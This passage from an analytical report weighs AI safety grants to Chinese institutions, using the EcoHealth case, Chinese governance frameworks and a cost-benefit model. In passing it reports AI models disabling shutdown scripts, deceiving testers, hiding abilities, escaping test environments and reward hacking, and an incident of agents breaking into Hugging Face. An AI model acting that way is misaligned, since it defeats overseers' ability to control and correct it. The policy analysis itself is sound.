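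Some of the research combined parts of different coronaviruses, so in 2016 the NIH added a safety condition. EcoHealth had to stop the experiments and report the result if a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as much as its parent strain. The NIH renewed the grant in July 2019. By the end of that year, EcoHealth staff had met their Wuhan colleagues in person at least 20 times.

Then Covid-19 broke out in Wuhan. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) sets out what followed. On 19 April 2020 the NIH told EcoHealth to stop paying the institute while it looked into allegations that the virus had come from there. Five days later it cancelled the whole grant. EcoHealth appealed, and in July the NIH reinstated the grant but suspended it in the same letter. The NIH also asked EcoHealth to arrange an outside inspection of the Wuhan laboratory, which a New York nonprofit had little chance of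 doing. The inspector general later found that the cancellation had broken federal rules, as The Intercept (2023) reported.

After that, the dispute was mostly about records. EcoHealth submitted its fifth annual report in August 2021, almost two years late. NIH experts thought that one experiment in it might have exceeded the tenfold limit. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the same experiment a year earlier, and the NIH asked for the original laboratory notebooks to check. EcoHealth did not have them, so it forwarded the request to Wuhan, but it never received them. Its agreement with the institute also lacked a required clause giving it access to the institute's records.

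EcoHealth damaged itself further by saying that the NIH's computer system had locked it out when the report was due. The logs showed no lockout and recorded EcoHealth using the system on 72 days over the two years in question.

The NIH ended the Wuhan institute's share of the grant in August 2022. In September 2023 the health department debarred the institute from federal funding for ten years. The department suspended EcoHealth in May 2024. In January 2025 it debarred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years, according to the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025). The committee's Republican majority took credit for uncovering the evidence. Democrats on its coronavirus panel concluded that EcoHealth had not caused the pandemic, but criticised its conduct and questioned its truthfulness.

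The department's stated concerns were weak oversight of risky research, misleading statements and poor management of grants, so it did not need to show that the virus had leaked from a laboratory. A funder could therefore fail an investigation prompted by a disaster it did nothing to cause.

The damage extended to EcoHealth's grants for work outside China. The audit covered two other NIH awards to EcoHealth, for virus research in South-East Asia and Bangladesh. They were worth $4.2 million, seven times what the Wuhan institute had received. The NIH put both under stricter monitoring because it thought EcoHealth had supervised the institute badly. When EcoHealth was suspended in 2024, it had three active NIH grants, none for work in China.

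Other researchers were affected too. The inspector general recommended closer monitoring of every NIH grant recipient with foreign partners. In May 2025 the NIH stopped issuing new awards that included foreign subawards until it had a better way to track them, and Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous virus research in China. EcoHealth was only one cause of these changes. A separate audit, HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required*, had found that most of the audit reports due from foreign recipients were missing.

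### Where the comparison holds

An AI safety grant could also pass from an American funder through an intermediary to a state-backed laboratory in China. Its purpose would again be protective, and some of the work could be dual-use. Relations might be friendly for years and then break down when the funder most needed cooperation. After an accident, the laboratory would have strong reasons to say nothing, and its government might forbid it to speak.

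The Wuhan grant became notorious because a pandemic began in the city where the money had gone. The nearest AI equivalent might be a devastating cyberattack carried out with a Chinese open-weight model that a Western-funded group had tested. Even if the group had warned the developer, investigators would want to know what it had found, whom it had told and whether its tests had helped to improve the model's hacking ability.

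Records are easier to keep in AI research. A funder can ask for copies of code, test results and safety reports as the work proceeds, rather than having to request them from Beijing after a crisis. EcoHealth's experience is a strong argument for making every payment conditional on receiving these copies. This would work for tests of public models, but work on unreleased models would raise the same secrecy problem as progress reports. Funders may therefore be unable to get records out of China for the projects that most need them.

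Public funders are closer to EcoHealth's position than private funders are. The government can't debar a foundation from spending its own money. But Congress can demand the foundation's documents and question its tax status, and many of its grantees depend on federal grants or contracts. Both kinds of funder need a lawyer to check American limits on research ties with particular Chinese institutions before they pay anyone.

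The comparison with EcoHealth probably exaggerates the usual risk, though it shows how bad the outcome can be. A pandemic began in the city where EcoHealth's partner was based, and EcoHealth filed a report late and gave a false excuse. Most foreign research grants attract no political attention.

### What a scandal would cost

The largest cost to many funders would be at home. Suppose a foundation spends $50 million a year on AI policy in the United States, and a $500,000 grant to China brings a 5 per cent chance of a scandal that makes this work a tenth less effective for two years. The expected loss is

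0.05 × 0.10 × 2 × $50 million = $500,000,

which is as much as the grant itself. A foundation with only $5 million of policy work would expect to lose $50,000. The percentages are guesses, but the calculation suggests that the biggest American safety funders may be the wrong ones to pay for work in China. A donor with no lobbying to protect could make the same grant at much lower risk.

The 5 per cent should include only the risk that the grant adds. Officials already attack effective altruist funders, and would continue to do so even if nobody funded work in China. A grant could still make those attacks more damaging. Critics have so far had to rely on op-eds, forum accounts and shared donors, and a payment to a Chinese institution would be much easier to explain at a congressional hearing.

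Other grantees would share the damage, though they had no say in the decision. Coefficient Giving also supports Redwood Research, an American nonprofit that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and that is funded by a $36 million grant (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). An AI company that disliked such an investigation could point out that the investigators' main donor also funded a laboratory in Beijing. That would have no bearing on the findings, but a nervous official might ignore them because of it.

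Researchers of Chinese origin in the United States could suffer most from a backlash in Washington. Funders would naturally ask them to advise on such a grant, because they can read the proposals and may know the applicants, but those ties could later bring them under suspicion. In 2018 the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that came to include prosecutions of academics accused of hiding links to China. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the programme in 2022, but scientists who remember it may well refuse to review a proposal from Beijing, or leave the field altogether. If a grant drove even a few of them out of American safety research, the United States could lose more expertise than the grant built in China.

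These harms also affect some kinds of American work more than others. If a technical group publishes its methods, others can check them whatever they think of its donors. An organisation that advises Congress depends on members trusting its motives, and it may need years to regain the trust of an office that has cut off contact.

### Contact as a source of insight

Some people who have worked on China for the US government see contact with Chinese AI experts as useful to American security. Jeannette Chu was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, so she has reason to take the risk of helping China seriously. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Chu said that talks show Washington where China is going with AI, how it is getting there and what has failed. In her view, refusing contact means giving up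 the chance to understand China's weaknesses.

Chu was defending talks between governments, so the argument has to be adapted before it supports a grant. Private contacts can reach people whom officials cannot. Razdan reported that Chinese technology companies refused to meet the congressional advisers who came in July. Some of those companies do talk to safety researchers. A Chinese group that publishes tests of DeepSeek's models also gives American officials free information about those models. But if the group would have published the tests without a grant, funding it gives officials no additional information.

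The administration has also made contact more respectable by seeking its own AI dialogue with Beijing. A funder could reasonably say it was supporting the sort of technical exchange Bessent wanted. But official approval can disappear quickly. The NIH reviewed the Wuhan project, attached conditions and renewed the grant, then cancelled it nine months later.

The bigger difficulty is that Chinese officials would also hear this defence. Chu talked about understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to "exploit" them. If a foundation told a congressional committee that its grants gave Washington insight into Chinese AI, the Ministry of State Security could quote the testimony against every researcher the foundation had paid. A safer answer would be that the grantees publish their results for everyone, including both governments, and that the foundation collects nothing else. That would win less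 support in Congress than a promise of intelligence, but the foundation could repeat it in Beijing without endangering anyone.

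## Whether the work would serve the Chinese state's priorities

A foundation whose grantees publish everything cannot control how Chinese companies and ministries use the results. The state can also shape the research itself, through the universities, committees and rules that researchers in China depend on.

China's main official document on AI risk, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), uses *anquan*, a word that can mean either safety or security, in its Chinese title. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published the framework on 14 September under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). One entry in its list of risks from models covers attackers who use malicious instructions to bypass a model's guardrails and make it output illegal information, which in China includes forbidden political speech. The next entry covers models that seize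 system permissions, deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 adds that some models have disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and that others have broken out of test environments into real systems.

TC260 also counts export controls by "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, as an *anquan* risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. A Chinese centre for AI *anquan* could therefore spend its money on replacing Nvidia's chips and still be working on *anquan* as TC260 uses the term.

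The framework is guidance, not law. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law calls it a yardstick regulators can use when supervising companies, according to the Hangzhou news site 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

Political content is subject to much firmer rules. Alex Colville of the China Media Project describes standards that the CAC released in March 2025, to take effect that November. Developers must guard against 31 main risks and keep at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly. Some of the risks would be familiar to Western testers, but violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first. One set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. A company cannot legally launch a model in China until it has filed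 the model with the CAC and met the standards.

The nearest equivalent for loss of control is a set of guidelines on AI agents from May 2026. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk and tell developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. That instruction is much weaker than a requirement to write at least 2,000 test questions and keep them up to date.

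### Alignment and censorship

The CAC's standards rely on ordinary safety techniques. Developers filter the training data, label examples as acceptable or unacceptable, and red-team the model, which means asking it questions designed to draw out bad answers.

Alignment training works the same way whatever the developer wants to forbid. In a simplified version of RLHF, in which people's ratings guide the training, the developer gives each answer a score

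R = H − λF,

where H is how helpful people find the answer, F is 1 if the answer contains something forbidden and 0 if it does not, and λ is the penalty. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose that a full answer has a helpfulness of 0.9, a polite refusal has 0.2, and the penalty is 1. On a permitted subject, the full answer wins by 0.9 to 0.2. On a forbidden one, it scores −0.1, so the model learns to refuse. The calculation is the same for nerve gas and for Taiwan's democracy. The developer decides what its raters should mark as forbidden, and in China the state makes much of that decision for it.

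Chinese models already censor themselves fairly well. Colville asked three of them, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek replied only that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes but also praised the government's efforts. Asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model denied that it had happened.

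Companies in China need censorship to launch their products, so they will pay for it themselves. Foreign money for basic refusal training would therefore add almost nothing, which limits the damage a Western grant could do.

Jailbreak resistance is a harder case. Someone who can trick a model into planning a cyberattack can probably also get it to discuss Xinjiang, and a general defence would stop both. This drawback matters because jailbreak resistance otherwise looked like one of the better things to fund.

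Open-weight models raise the same problem. TC260, like Western researchers, worries that users can remove the models' safeguards. A method that stops criminals from removing a downloaded model's limits on biological weapons could also stop a student in Chengdu from removing its limits on political questions.

Other safety work is of little use to a censor. Testing whether a model can help grow a pathogen, or whether it disables its own shutdown script, does not make the model better at avoiding political topics. Unlearning is less clear-cut, because although a list of dangerous laboratory methods has no political use, the technique for deleting them from a model could also delete what the model has learned about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Interpretability could work against censorship if researchers used it to show that a model still contains a fact its developer trained it not to mention.

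Like the worry about reliability, this is partly an objection to publishing alignment research anywhere. It is stronger against a grant in China, because the funder knows in advance that any company adopting the method must also enforce the state's political rules.

Official statements often treat control over AI and political control as one subject. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website that the 2025 framework aimed to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Officials can sincerely hold all three aims. An AI system that nobody could stop would threaten the Communist Party too, so Beijing has its own reasons to prevent one. But it has no reason to share a Western donor's view of who should control AI in the meantime.

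### How the state steers research

Research grants are the most visible channel for the state's priorities. *AI entanglements*, a report by the German China think tank MERICS, examined AI papers that European and Chinese researchers co-wrote between 2017 and 2022. About half disclosed their funding, and 80 per cent of those had Chinese funders. Chinese government programmes provided the disclosed funding in 60 per cent of cases. Researchers credited the National Key R&D Programs, which fund national strategic priorities, in 1,823 papers, about a tenth of those with a disclosed funder. These figures cover AI in general and only papers with a European co-author, so the state's share of safety funding could be higher or lower.

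A ministry can discourage a subject without forbidding it. If a professor can get money for ten students to work on agent security and none for work on deception, most of the students will study agent security. A foreign grant could pay for work on deception, but it could also free up the professor's existing funds for whatever the ministry prefers.

The state also influences universities through their presidents, who are generally Party officials and so keep research in line with national objectives, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. The 2023 amendment to the Charity Law, which calls for upholding Party leadership, puts similar pressure on charities. Its language is too general to determine which experiments a charity runs, but it gives officials grounds to object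 to a project and managers a reason to avoid one that might cause trouble.

Career incentives probably affect more researchers than direct orders do. Chinese academics often advise senior leaders, and Singer and colleagues describe them as a main route by which policy ideas reach the government. Ambitious researchers can see which subjects lead to committee seats. In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, according to AI Safety in China. Its chair is Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who used the first meeting to call for work on frontier risks. One of the vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. TC260's priorities for the year included agent safety, guardrails and data security but had no separate heading for loss of control, so researchers who want their work in a national standard have good reason to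 study guardrails.

Officials and university managers can also block a topic before any work begins. Under the Overseas NGO Law, a funder that files its activities through a Chinese partner must tell the partner the subject before the money arrives. A university is unlikely to back a study of how chatbots handle questions about Xinjiang, and most applicants know this and would not propose one. The funder would then see sensible, uncontroversial applications and could not tell how many others applicants had been afraid to write.

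Steering can happen even after a project ends. A funder may pay for a jailbreak defence and choose every test prompt, but it has no control over the list of forbidden subjects a company later adds.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The official body that Western funders are most likely to meet is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, Singer and colleagues trace it to a small group of well-connected experts, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. The association debuted in February 2025 at an event that Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and the Shanghai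 Qizhi Institute hosted alongside the Paris AI summit.

Some of these people are worried about catastrophe. Yao told the World AI Conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Fu, Yao and Xue all took part in international discussions of AI risk before the association existed.

The association does less than its name suggests. It mainly represents China in international talks and advises the government, and in mid-2025 it showed no sign of testing models. Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. The association's website appeared only in English. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of its English name. Fu said the government supported the association but did not make clear which part of the government. One surprising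 member, an industrial research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, also does testing for the military industry.

Singer and colleagues think that the government backs the association mostly because it wants a place in global discussions. A Western partner could therefore lend the association prestige without adding to China's safety research. But experts have also used the government's wish for that place to gain an official body for their own concerns. Two months after the launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI that warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues suggest that the group may be influencing the leadership, though the timing alone cannot prove it.

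Official bodies can also lose their importance quickly. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a new World AI Cooperation Organization will replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. A funder that made a three-year grant to win the association's favour might find that the association had lost its influence to another body by the second year.

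### Surveillance and military research

The best evidence that foreign collaboration has served the Chinese state's priorities comes from AI research outside safety. In December 2025, the business intelligence firm Strategy Risks published *Shared Labs, Shared Harm* with funding from the Human Rights Foundation. It covers two state-backed institutions, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). SAIRI is easily confused with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has a different director.

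Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI) have written roughly 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025). The technologies in these papers include tracking people through crowds, infrared detection and gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk. Lu Jun, a senior scientist from the company that built the policing system behind mass detention in Xinjiang, has directed SAIRI since 2020. Zhejiang Lab has received at least $1.25 billion from its provincial government and works with six military institutes. Britain's public research funder gave $13 million to a University of Bath programme that listed Zhejiang Lab as a partner.

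Strategy Risks traced these links through co-authorship and the funders credited in the papers. SAIRI's papers credited the US National Science Foundation 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once. These records show who worked together and who helped to pay, but not that the police used the results or that Western money reached China. Strategy Risks itself says that Chinese laboratories rarely receive the grants directly. Some of the alleged uses are speculative, such as the claim that medical imaging techniques could be extended to mass identification.

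The total of 3,000 papers also covers everything the two institutions wrote with foreigners, not just surveillance research. None of the projects the Human Rights Foundation describes is AI safety research. The findings are better evidence of who Chinese laboratories associate with than of what would happen to a grant for testing AI models for deception.

MERICS used a larger sample and a more careful method. Of the 36,951 joint European-Chinese AI papers it found, 16,386 (44 per cent) had a co-author from a Chinese institution controlled by or closely tied to the military. MERICS cautions that these links do not all carry the same risk, so it searched the papers for keywords connected with surveillance, cybersecurity, information operations and other military uses, and checked which of them involved institutions that were especially risky in those fields.

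Some joint research between Western and Chinese academics is hard to defend. In 2022 a researcher at the German military's university in Munich and colleagues at a People's Liberation Army university co-authored a study on extracting data from remote-sensing images. Automated targeting depends on work of this kind. In 2021 a researcher at the University of Huddersfield and Chinese co-authors wrote a paper on detecting "abnormal" behaviour in surveillance video. The co-authors' university runs joint laboratories with the Ministry of Public Security.

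MERICS did not count safety research separately, and most of its data predates the field's recent growth in China, so neither study measures how often safety projects end up serving surveillance. The studies do show that a harmless-sounding field like computer vision can produce tools for the police, and that European universities often failed to notice or did not mind.

Vetting the partner would not be enough to solve the problem. MERICS left Tsinghua off its list of risky institutions, even though Tsinghua does important military AI research and trains military students in computer science. A rule against funding any university with military ties would exclude much of China's safety community. If the rule exempts civilian departments, the funder has to judge each project and who will use it. Zhejiang Lab poses the same difficulty. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, has been its director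 since 2023. He sits on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI and signed a 2024 declaration urging cooperation on AI risks.

### Official views of loss of control

The state's priorities have moved closer to those of Western safety researchers. AsiaOne traces the change through TC260's annual frameworks. The 2024 version said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. By 2026 TC260 was describing incidents that had already happened and calling for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks.

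*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, Carnegie, 2025) finds growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models, alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. Colville is more sceptical, pointing out that ten of the 17 companies that signed China's AI safety commitments in December 2024 also contributed to the CAC's content standards, so by "safety testing" they may largely have meant political testing. Both readings can be right, since the same company can censor its chatbot and pay for a test of whether the chatbot evades shutdown, as DeepSeek has done.

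The strongest evidence that loss of control ranks low comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that tests models. In November 2025 it published a report that ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT gave loss of control over human-level AI a "medium-low" priority because it judged this risk unlikely in the near term, though very severe. CAICT gave a higher priority, medium, to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries.

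Western safety funders would usually multiply the harm by its probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, such a leak has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given year and would cost $20 million, while loss of control has a one in 10,000 chance and would cost $10 trillion. The expected cost is $10 million for the leak and $1 billion for loss of control, a hundred times as much. CAICT and a Western foundation could therefore agree on the facts and still spend their money differently.

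CAICT's ranking may already be out of date, because it came out eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and TC260 now cites such behaviour as a present problem. In February 2026 CAICT also added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. Similarly, CAICT's original benchmark, from April 2024, included a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI, but the results it published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. A funder should therefore give more weight to the tests a state body publishes than to the risks it lists.

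Until recently, biological misuse received even less official attention. A government white paper on arms control from November 2025 warned about AI and dual-use chemicals, but did not mention AI in its passages on biological weapons. CAICT's report that month did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. By September 2026, the CAC had flagged biological risks from AI along with loss of control.

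### What the state would leave unfunded

The two sets of priorities now overlap a good deal. The last column of the table is a judgement about how much a foreign grant could add.

| Subject | What Western safety funders want | What the Chinese state has done | Room for a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Early warning of new abilities, and models that refuse to help attackers | Tested coding models and issued public warnings | Small |
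| Everyday failures of agents | Firm limits on what agents can do | Issued guidelines and begun work on standards | Small |
| Biological misuse | Tests and safeguards before release | Issued a recent warning, with little published testing | Fairly large |
| Loss of control | Tests for deception and shutdown evasion, and ways to prevent them | Named it as a risk, but tested for it irregularly | Large |
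| Public comparison of companies | Scores for named models | Usually published anonymous results | Large, but sensitive |
| Slowing or stopping development | Agreed thresholds for a halt | Put innovation first | Large, but sensitive |
| Governments' misuse of AI | Research on surveillance and censorship | Silenced some critics | None that is safe for researchers |

A shared concern can reduce the need for foreign money, as in cybersecurity. CAICT tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated 11 medium or high risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. The state already has the staff and motive to repeat such tests. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, has also called for regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and weak guardrails, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026),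 a report on China National Radio's website, 央广网. A foreign grant in any of those areas could soon duplicate official work.

The state has little reason to pay for public comparisons of companies when the results may embarrass a national champion. CAICT tends to publish anonymous results, which suits an agency that needs companies' cooperation but does not let customers choose the safer model or let researchers check whether a particular developer has improved. An independent group can name the companies, as Concordia AI and Fangcun AI have done with DeepSeek, but it takes a bigger risk if its money comes from abroad.

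Research on slowing AI down meets more direct resistance. TC260 describes innovation and development as the "first priority", and Beijing has rejected American calls for a slowdown. Chinese scholars can still discuss stopping AI if they propose that the state hold the power to do it. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed that the State Council should be able to suspend the development of systems that threaten human survival, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. A funder could support technical work on what those conditions should be, but paying people to campaign publicly for restraints on Chinese companies would probably endanger them.

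Nobody in Beijing will fund research on how the Chinese government could misuse AI, and a foreign foundation could not safely pay people in China to do it. Researchers abroad can study censorship in Chinese models, as Colville did through an American provider. If a foundation funds only the safety subjects that Beijing tolerates in China, it should also fund research on government misuse elsewhere, or its grants will start to reflect the state's priorities.

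Loss of control and biological misuse are the subjects with the most room for further work inside China. Officials have endorsed both, so researchers can study them openly, but the state has published few tests of either. That could change quickly. If CAICT begins to publish regular results from tests of whether models deceive, evade shutdown or help with pathogens, a new foreign grant for the same tests would mostly replace state money.

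## Which kinds of grant the arguments favour

A funder has to weigh a grant's benefits, leaks and political risks together. One simple way to do this is to write the value of a grant, V, as

V = a(qB − K) − bL.

Here, a is additionality, q is the chance that a developer adopts the result, and B is the benefit if it does. K is the expected harm from making Chinese AI more capable. The letter b now stands for the chance of a political backlash in Beijing or Washington, and L is the loss if one occurs. B, K and L can be measured in any common unit.

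The benefit and the capability harm both scale with additionality, but the backlash does not. If a university would have run the project anyway, the grant causes neither benefit nor harm, yet a hostile official can still object to the payment. A grant with low additionality therefore carries the full political risk with only part of the benefit. However, if the recipient spends the money the grant frees up on capability work, the capability harm, K, should be higher.

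For example, if q = 0.3, B = 10, K = 0.5 and L = 20, the term in brackets is 0.3 × 10 − 0.5 = 2.5. With full additionality, the grant breaks even when 20b = 2.5, which is a backlash risk of 12.5 per cent. With a = 0.8, it breaks even at 10 per cent.

The limit is sensitive to the other numbers. If the chance of adoption is 0.2 instead of 0.3, a fully additional grant breaks even at 7.5 per cent. If L is only 10, perhaps because the donor pays for no policy work in Washington, the original limit doubles to 25 per cent.

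### The least certain terms

Backlash is the hardest part to estimate, because neither government is known to have punished anyone over an AI safety grant to China. The general political mood is also hard to judge. In September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", and Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" (SCSP, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). That same month, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. In November, according to Maxwell, the United States and nine allies signed a pact to secure the AI supply chain against China, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

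A sensible person could put the risk for the same grant at 2 per cent or at 20 per cent. With the numbers above and full additionality, V would be 2.1 at 2 per cent and −1.5 at 20 per cent. The expected loss is b times L, so someone who underestimates both by half underestimates the expected loss by three-quarters.

The chance of adoption is nearly as uncertain, because it is unclear whether any Chinese company has changed a model at outside researchers' request. A funder can at least ask developers what they would use. Additionality is the easiest term to check, since a recipient can show its earlier budgets.

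### Six ways to spend the same sum

The figures in this table are guesses based on the evidence about each kind of recipient. They assume every option costs the same, with B = 10 and L = 20 throughout.

| Option | a | q | K | b | V | V if b doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluator in China | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 8% | 0.83 | −0.77 |
| University laboratory | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 5% | 0.50 | −0.50 |
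| State-backed laboratory | 0.3 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 10% | −1.10 | −3.10 |
| Fellowships abroad | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 3% | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Programme in Singapore or Hong Kong | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 3% | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Scientific dialogues | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 2% | 0.58 | 0.18 |

The independent evaluator ranks first, but it falls to second-last if the backlash risk is twice as high as assumed, and only dialogues then still do more good than harm. The state-backed laboratory does badly in both cases. A funder who is fairly confident that the political risk is low should therefore consider evaluators, and one who cannot judge that risk should start with dialogues.

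### Recipients inside China

Concordia AI and Fangcun AI are the closest existing examples of independent evaluators. Both have published unflattering results about DeepSeek's models, but neither has a public budget that would show what a test costs. Such groups can also share findings abroad. According to Maxwell, Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia AI hosted. The backlash risk in the table is fairly high because these groups name the companies they test.

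A newer group is asking for donations to place staff with Chinese developers' safety teams, where they would find and repair flaws in reinforcement learning environments. These are software environments in which a model practises tasks and has its attempts scored, and Chinese developers get some of them from outside vendors. Flaws in an environment can lead to reward hacking, in which the model scores well without doing the task as intended. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026), the group says that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released for its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through their Git logs, which record changes to code.

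Adoption looks likely, because employees of Chinese laboratories often take the group's courses, and CMLKevin and Sun report direct interest from the laboratories. They estimate that only five to ten people at each of the main companies work on alignment and reducing harm, because project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities.

But better training environments also produce better models, so a company that cared only about sales might well pay for the repairs. K is therefore higher for this group than for one that only tests finished models. The group also plans to publish regular reports on the failures it finds. A Western funder could pay for those reports and leave the developers to pay for the repairs.

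The additionality of 0.6 for a university laboratory comes from the earlier example in which a group moved $200,000 of its own money elsewhere. The most similar real project is the safety hub at Tsinghua, whose donors are unknown.

State-backed laboratories have better access to standards committees, so the table gives them the highest chance of adoption. But they also have the most money of their own, and some of them train models. The Human Rights Foundation has attacked Western universities, including MIT, Stanford and Oxford, over joint papers with two such institutions, and a direct payment would be easier to attack. Western researchers can agree on test methods with the Shanghai AI Laboratory with each side paying its own staff.

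### Fellowships abroad

A fellowship helps a Chinese developer only if the fellow returns to China and a developer there uses what they learned. If half the fellows return and two-fifths of those join or advise a developer that does so, each fellowship has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 chance of helping a developer this way. Fellows who stay abroad may still do good work, but a funder could have paid researchers from any country to do it.

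The general case for sending Chinese researchers abroad has weakened. According to Stan, Peking and Tsinghua universities now lead the ranking of where elite AI researchers work, while ETH Zurich and Oxford have dropped out of the top group. Safety is a partial exception because so many people with practical experience of it work in California and London.

Hosts may have reasons to refuse fellows from China. Helen Toner of Georgetown University has suggested that close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals could make it harder to get an American security clearance, according to 80,000 Hours. A young American researcher who hopes to work for the government might therefore avoid mentoring one.

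Short visits cost much less than a year abroad. Donors on Manifund gave $702 towards one researcher's trip from China to ControlConf, a conference on keeping AI systems under control. With $50,000, a funder could make about 70 grants of that size and see which visitors kept in touch before offering anyone a longer stay.

### Singapore and Hong Kong

The traveller, Yuanyuan Sun, had earlier raised money to connect AI safety groups in the West and China. In *AI Governance Exchange (focus on China, AI safety), Seed Funding*, Sun asked Manifund's donors for up to $20,000 to set up a nonprofit in Singapore in the spring of 2025. Sun was a former machine learning engineer, and Sun's one colleague, Jeffery Wang, had done policy research at ByteDance. They were living on savings and had raised nothing in the previous year.

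The first $5,000 was for setting up a legal entity: $2,000 for incorporation and legal advice, $1,500 for a local director, $1,000 for bookkeeping and an audit, and $500 for an office address. Another $7,000 would cover a month of travel, desks and small workshops in Singapore, and $8,000 would pay the two of them for that month. Singapore was about to host a major machine learning conference, and Sun pointed out that many Chinese and American researchers could not easily visit each other's countries.

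Sun planned to explain the Chinese government to Western organisations and to give Chinese developers teaching materials on subjects such as the EU's code of practice for AI. The pair also wanted to help others demonstrate dangerous AI abilities in ways that would persuade Chinese policymakers. Austin Chen approved the project for Manifund, writing that such expertise was "sorely needed".

Sun's project raised $12,365. Manifund's *Yuanyuan Sun* shows that $12,000 of this (97 per cent) came from a single donation, so one person decided whether the project got more than a few hundred dollars. Additionality was probably close to 100 per cent. The results are harder to judge, because the proposal gave no target for how many developers or officials it would reach and described failure as unlikely. Sun later submitted a final report and then helped build what CMLKevin and Sun call one of the largest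 AI safety communities in China. The seed money was very good value if it kept Sun in the field, but the later success could also have happened without it.

Sun argued that a group in Singapore would be independent of both governments and could start projects too sensitive for Chinese organisations. An earlier version of the proposal on Manifund said more bluntly that the Chinese government tightly controls nonprofits. A Singapore address simplifies payments and records, but it does not hide a project's purpose. Sun also wrote that the group's connections would eventually help shape Chinese policy on extreme risks, and an official in Beijing could object to that wherever the office was.

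Larger groups have made the same choice. Jonathan, a project manager at Concordia AI's Singapore office, previously worked on foreign affairs and defence for the Singapore government and co-wrote a report on AI safety in the country, according to Luma's *AI Governance in Singapore*. People like Jonathan can explain each side to the other, but they are unlikely to see a DeepSeek model before its release, so the table lists a low chance of adoption for this option.

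The University of Hong Kong has an AI governance hub whose mission includes dialogue on coordination between China and the United States. The hub also trains leaders from other parts of Asia, so a grant could support work on China as one part of a wider programme. Hong Kong is closer to mainland researchers than Singapore, but it is less neutral. Its 2020 national security law punishes collusion with foreign forces, so a funder would need local legal advice about any project that tries to influence policy.

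### Dialogues and translation

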